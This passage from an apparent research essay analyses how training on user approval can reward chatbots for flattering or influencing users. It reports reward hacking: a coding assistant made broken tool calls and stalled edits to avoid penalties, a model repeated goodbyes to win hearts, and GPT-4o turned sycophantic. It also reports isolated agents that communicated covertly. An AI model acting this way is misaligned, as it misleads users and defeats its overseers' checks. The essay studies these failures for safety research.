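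These figures assume that a rater's opinion of a reply never varies. If it varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total for a bonus of 0.3 rises from 36 to 100. Even if flattery added no bonus, 64 of those would still be needed. So for moderate influence, ordinary disagreement among raters could add more to the total than decoupling does.

Rating two independently sampled queries after the same sent reply removes the noise from the bonus, because the bonus is in both ratings and cancels when they are compared. In the original example, with no random variation in opinion, four such pairs give the same precision as 36 single ratings. Four pairs are also enough when the bonus is 3. This design needs a third reply at every turn, or 15,000 replies for the 1,000 conversations, and the first query must not influence the rating of the second.

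Each of these totals is for one choice in one context. With a bonus of 0.3 and no other noise, 5,000 single ratings would cover about 139 unrelated choices. The same ratings can cover more choices if a language model applies what it learns about flattery in one conversation to others, but we can't tell from this calculation how many more.

### A hundred million steps and fifteen minutes

Early experiments on learning from approval used very different amounts of feedback. In their 2020 apple-collecting tests, Uesato and colleagues trained their approval agents for about 100 million steps, with a neural network as the rater. A person giving one rating per second would need more than three years without a break to rate that many steps. They acknowledged that needing this many ratings would be a serious problem with human raters. However, they were studying what behaviour training would eventually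 produce rather than how quickly, and many of their experiments levelled off much sooner.

They contrasted their results with two earlier projects in which agents learned from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people each taught an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, typically giving about 1,000 feedback signals in 15 minutes. Six of the nine agents came to play better than their trainers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues taught agents simple tasks in Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes.

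Both projects needed less human feedback because they first trained part of the network to compress screen images, which requires no ratings, and because they stored the feedback and trained on it repeatedly. However, Arumugam and colleagues built on evidence that people praise good behaviour less once it becomes routine. A rating therefore depends partly on how the agent was behaving at the time, and reusing it can mislead an agent that has since improved.

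Uesato and colleagues took these results to suggest that approval could teach agents much faster than ordinary rewards. The results are weaker evidence for decoupled approval, because the human trainers rated actions the agents had just taken. In Bowling, they tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell. Someone rating an unsent reply can't see its outcome, and there appears to be no measurement of how many more ratings would be needed without that information.

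## How can later rounds of training restore the incentive?

The drawbacks discussed so far arise within a single round of training, in which a developer gathers data, trains a model and releases it. The developer usually then starts another round with data that the released model helped produce. The four designs cut the dependence of later contexts on earlier outputs only within a round. A flattering reply may earn no credit for the good mood it causes, but a user in that mood can still supply conversations and ratings for the next round and influence which version the developer keeps.

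### Why developers keep collecting data

A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the replies the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more ratings of the old replies don't solve this. A reward model generally can't match human judgement everywhere, so it fits best on the kinds of replies in its data. Training then pushes the policy towards other replies, where the fit is worse.

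The obvious remedy is to have people rate replies from the current policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a large reward model in place of the human raters. Their small reward models matched the large one more closely each round, though progress slowed after the third and the policy still exploited some of their errors at the end. Pooling the ratings from all rounds and restarting the policy from the same base model each time worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy had trouble recovering from earlier exploitation. The simulated rater never changed, so the experiment measured the benefit of collecting new ratings each round but not the risk that people's judgement shifts between rounds.

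Ackermann and colleagues propose keeping the old ratings and changing how much each one counts. If $\pi_1$ wrote the rated replies and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, a comparison between replies $y^+$ and $y^-$ in context $x$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_i(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The method gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Raters read nothing new, so the latest model cannot influence the ratings. On a summarisation task judged by another model, the method won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.9% for standard training.

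Reweighting probably explains only part of the gain. To keep the weights stable, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which shrinks a thousandfold ratio to a difference of less than 1%. In a single-run comparison, about two thirds of the gain remained when they kept the original reward model and changed only which earlier policy the new policy had to stay close to. Nobody appears to have tested whether the method protects against influence on raters.

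### Settling and steering

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that fits the behaviour it causes, but another model may have lower error because it steers people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Their example of a biased coin adapts easily to a chatbot. Suppose a model forecasts the chance $p$ that a user wants encouragement, and the chatbot acts on the forecast, which makes users want it more, so that the share who want it is $0.6 + 0.2p$. If the first forecast is 50%, the share is 70%, so retraining raises the forecast to 70%. Acting on that forecast raises the share to 74%. The next round raises it to 74.8%, and the forecasts settle at 75%. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is higher than 75%.

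| | Forecast | Share who then want encouragement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where retraining settles | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest error | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The steering forecast is off by nearly 7 points, but it makes users more alike, which more than makes up for the error. In general, let $\mu$ be how far users lean from an even split without influence, and let $\varepsilon$ be the strength of the influence. Retraining settles $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ away from one half, while the steering optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ away. In this example, both $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.2.

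Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, split a new model's error along these lines. Let $D(\phi)$ be the data people produce while the old model $\phi$ is in use, and $D(\theta)$ the data they would produce under the new model $\theta$. Then

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

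Retraining on the latest data improves only the learning term. Users' preferences can still drift, as they did from 70% to 75% in the example, even though no training step rewarded the model for changing them. The steering term matters once a developer compares versions of the model by the results each produces among its own users.

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model, either. Perdomo and colleagues' proof of convergence requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum and people who respond only weakly to changes in the model. Neural networks generally don't meet the first condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that much weaker conditions are enough for learning algorithms with low regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner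 compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model give the developer no reason to change it.

### Conversations from the previous version

Suppose a developer trains on fixed prefixes but replaces them each month with conversations from the deployed chatbot. If flattery raises the ratings of all later replies by the same amount, honest replies still rate higher than flattering ones in every round, so refreshing the prefixes changes the contexts without restoring the incentive to flatter.

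The result is different when influence favours itself. If flattery raises the reward only for later flattery, by 0.3, training favours it in any kind of context where the previous version flattered more than a third of the users. The next version then flatters more, and its conversations contain more users who rate flattery highly. Training never credits a reply for this effect, so checking the reward in any one round won't reveal the problem.

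Keeping a share of human-written conversations in every round would slow the loop. In a related result described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2023 that retraining a generative model partly on its own outputs stabilizes if the share of those outputs is small enough. The proof doesn't cover influence on users, and no one seems to have tested how much human-written conversation a chatbot would need.

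Some developers now run these rounds only hours apart. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding assistant on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, one user could use more than 30 versions in a week. Cursor wants fresh data because training on reactions to an older version increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

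The assistant found two ways to exploit this system. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the assistant learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Cursor began counting these calls as failures. The assistant also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that the assistant was editing less. Both fixes come from real use, but they depended on someone identifying the specific exploit. A gradual change in what users like would be harder to spot than a fall in the number of edits.

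### Hearts as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the most detailed public account of training a chatbot on its own users' reactions. The researchers used "Love Reactions", the hearts that people can attach to Meta AI's messages. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later.

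The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples from production, selected to raise the share with hearts to 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether the reply received a heart. They then used the reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions, which differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, on at least a million live prompts each.

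| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages, approx. | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the replies became more cheerful without becoming longer. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the researchers thought it useful only for tone and style.

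The goodbyes were the clearest example of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often use hearts to end a conversation on a good note. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

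Training scored each reply by whether a user was predicted to give it a heart, so it gave no direct credit for effects on later turns. The goodbyes show that this isn't enough when the ratings themselves reflect earlier turns. A user may give a heart for a whole conversation, but it is recorded on the closing message. Han and colleagues acknowledge it can be hard to tell whether feedback refers to the last reply or to something earlier. The loss of follow-up questions also fits the earlier example in which myopic training discouraged asking about customers, although a reward model that favours endings would have the same effect.

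The study covers one round. If Meta had collected its next data from the version with the highest weight, users would have seen about four times as many goodbyes. Users might have tired of the goodbyes, or kept giving them hearts out of habit.

The researchers tested reducing the weight on hearts as a countermeasure. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, though the word was still nearly three times as common as in the baseline. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but didn't test this.

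### Choosing the version people like

User ratings can also decide which model a company releases. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

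Like population-based selection, the release decision is an outer loop that can reward influence even if every training step was myopic. The effect grows with the time over which the developer measures success. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT for interaction rates and that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success. A version that makes people more dependent on it would do well on such measures.

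OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help, because people may come to regret advice they liked at first. But it also gives each version of the model credit for how it has changed its users by the time they answer. A long-term measure of whether the advice worked out is safer than one of how people feel about the chatbot.

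Developers could instead compare versions on the same stored conversations, so that no version benefits from users it has influenced. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier models on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. Selecting on fixed prompts may therefore lose little information. However, none of those models had trained on hearts, and the correlation could weaken once models learn to exploit the reward model. The researchers tested whether the scores forecast users' reactions, but did not test whether using fixed prompts protects against influence.

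OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It didn't report whether such tests would have caught the April update.

### Raters whose standards move

The people who rate replies also change between rounds. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. They included only models whose versions stayed fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

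The rise was 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers identified by network address and followed for at least a month. It was 1.50 points after the researchers accounted for how many votes each person had already cast. Reading many replies on the site may therefore explain some of the change, but new voters also arrived with higher standards than earlier ones. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

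Direct comparisons therefore held up much better than absolute verdicts. A thumbs-down from this year may not mean the same as one from last year, and a developer who pools ratings from both years could train a reward model that prefers last year's style only because raters were more lenient then. Comparing two replies in one sitting avoids this problem. It also removes corruption that affects both ratings equally, which is the kind that decoupled approval cancels.

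Chen and colleagues also tested a correction for absolute verdicts. For each model, they estimated each month's change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. The correction works because standards rose for all models together. If raters came to favour only warm replies, a developer would need separate reference pairs for warm and neutral replies. Nobody appears to have tried this or used the correction in training.

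Tastes for a single feature can change too. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) compared human reviews of machine-learning papers from 2018 to 2025 with reviews of the same papers that one family of language models wrote in early 2025. Human reviewers at first gave higher scores to abstracts with more long, non-technical words, but later gave them no advantage. The models' preference for such words was the same for papers from every year. Zheng's explanation is that elaborate prose stopped being a useful sign of effort once AI could produce it easily.

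This is a drawback of freezing the rater to prevent drift. Raters who see a great deal of flattery might also learn to discount it, but a frozen reward model would keep rewarding it. The reviews are only indirect evidence about chatbots, but they suggest developers should keep some fixed comparisons to measure drift while collecting new human judgements.

The usual remedies are simpler. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists calibration tasks and periodic audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for changes in a rater's state during the work, because these changes could distort the ratings and carry over into later training.

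### Notes that outlast the conversation

Both kinds of per-turn reset can leave in place what an assistant has stored outside the conversation. Suppose the chatbot saves a note that the owner of the business plan "responds well to encouragement". The note enters the context of later conversations, and perhaps next month's training data. Under a per-turn reset, the reply in which the chatbot saved the note gets no credit for later ratings, but a developer who compares versions after several weeks gives the version credit for its notes. The same is true of a coding assistant's files, because its earlier edits become the code it has to work on later.

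There is little evidence on the effect of user memory. OpenAI said that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. It didn't give figures or describe how it had checked.

A developer could delete all notes and restore all files between training episodes, but then the assistant would never be trained to use its own memory. Less drastically, the developer could treat notes like fixed prefixes, training the assistant on notes written before the round began and discarding any new ones. Raters could also judge each note for accuracy and usefulness when the assistant writes it, without seeing what follows. No published work seems to have tested any of these as a way to remove the incentive.

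Shared notes or files would also undermine context swapping, which assumes that the copies of a conversation can't affect one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other. A learner that can leave information for itself, or for copies with the same weights, may regain the benefit that rotation was meant to pass to a competitor. Developers should therefore test isolation before relying on it, for example by placing a harmless, unique string in one copy and searching the others for it. This test can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, and nobody appears to have tried it with context swapping.
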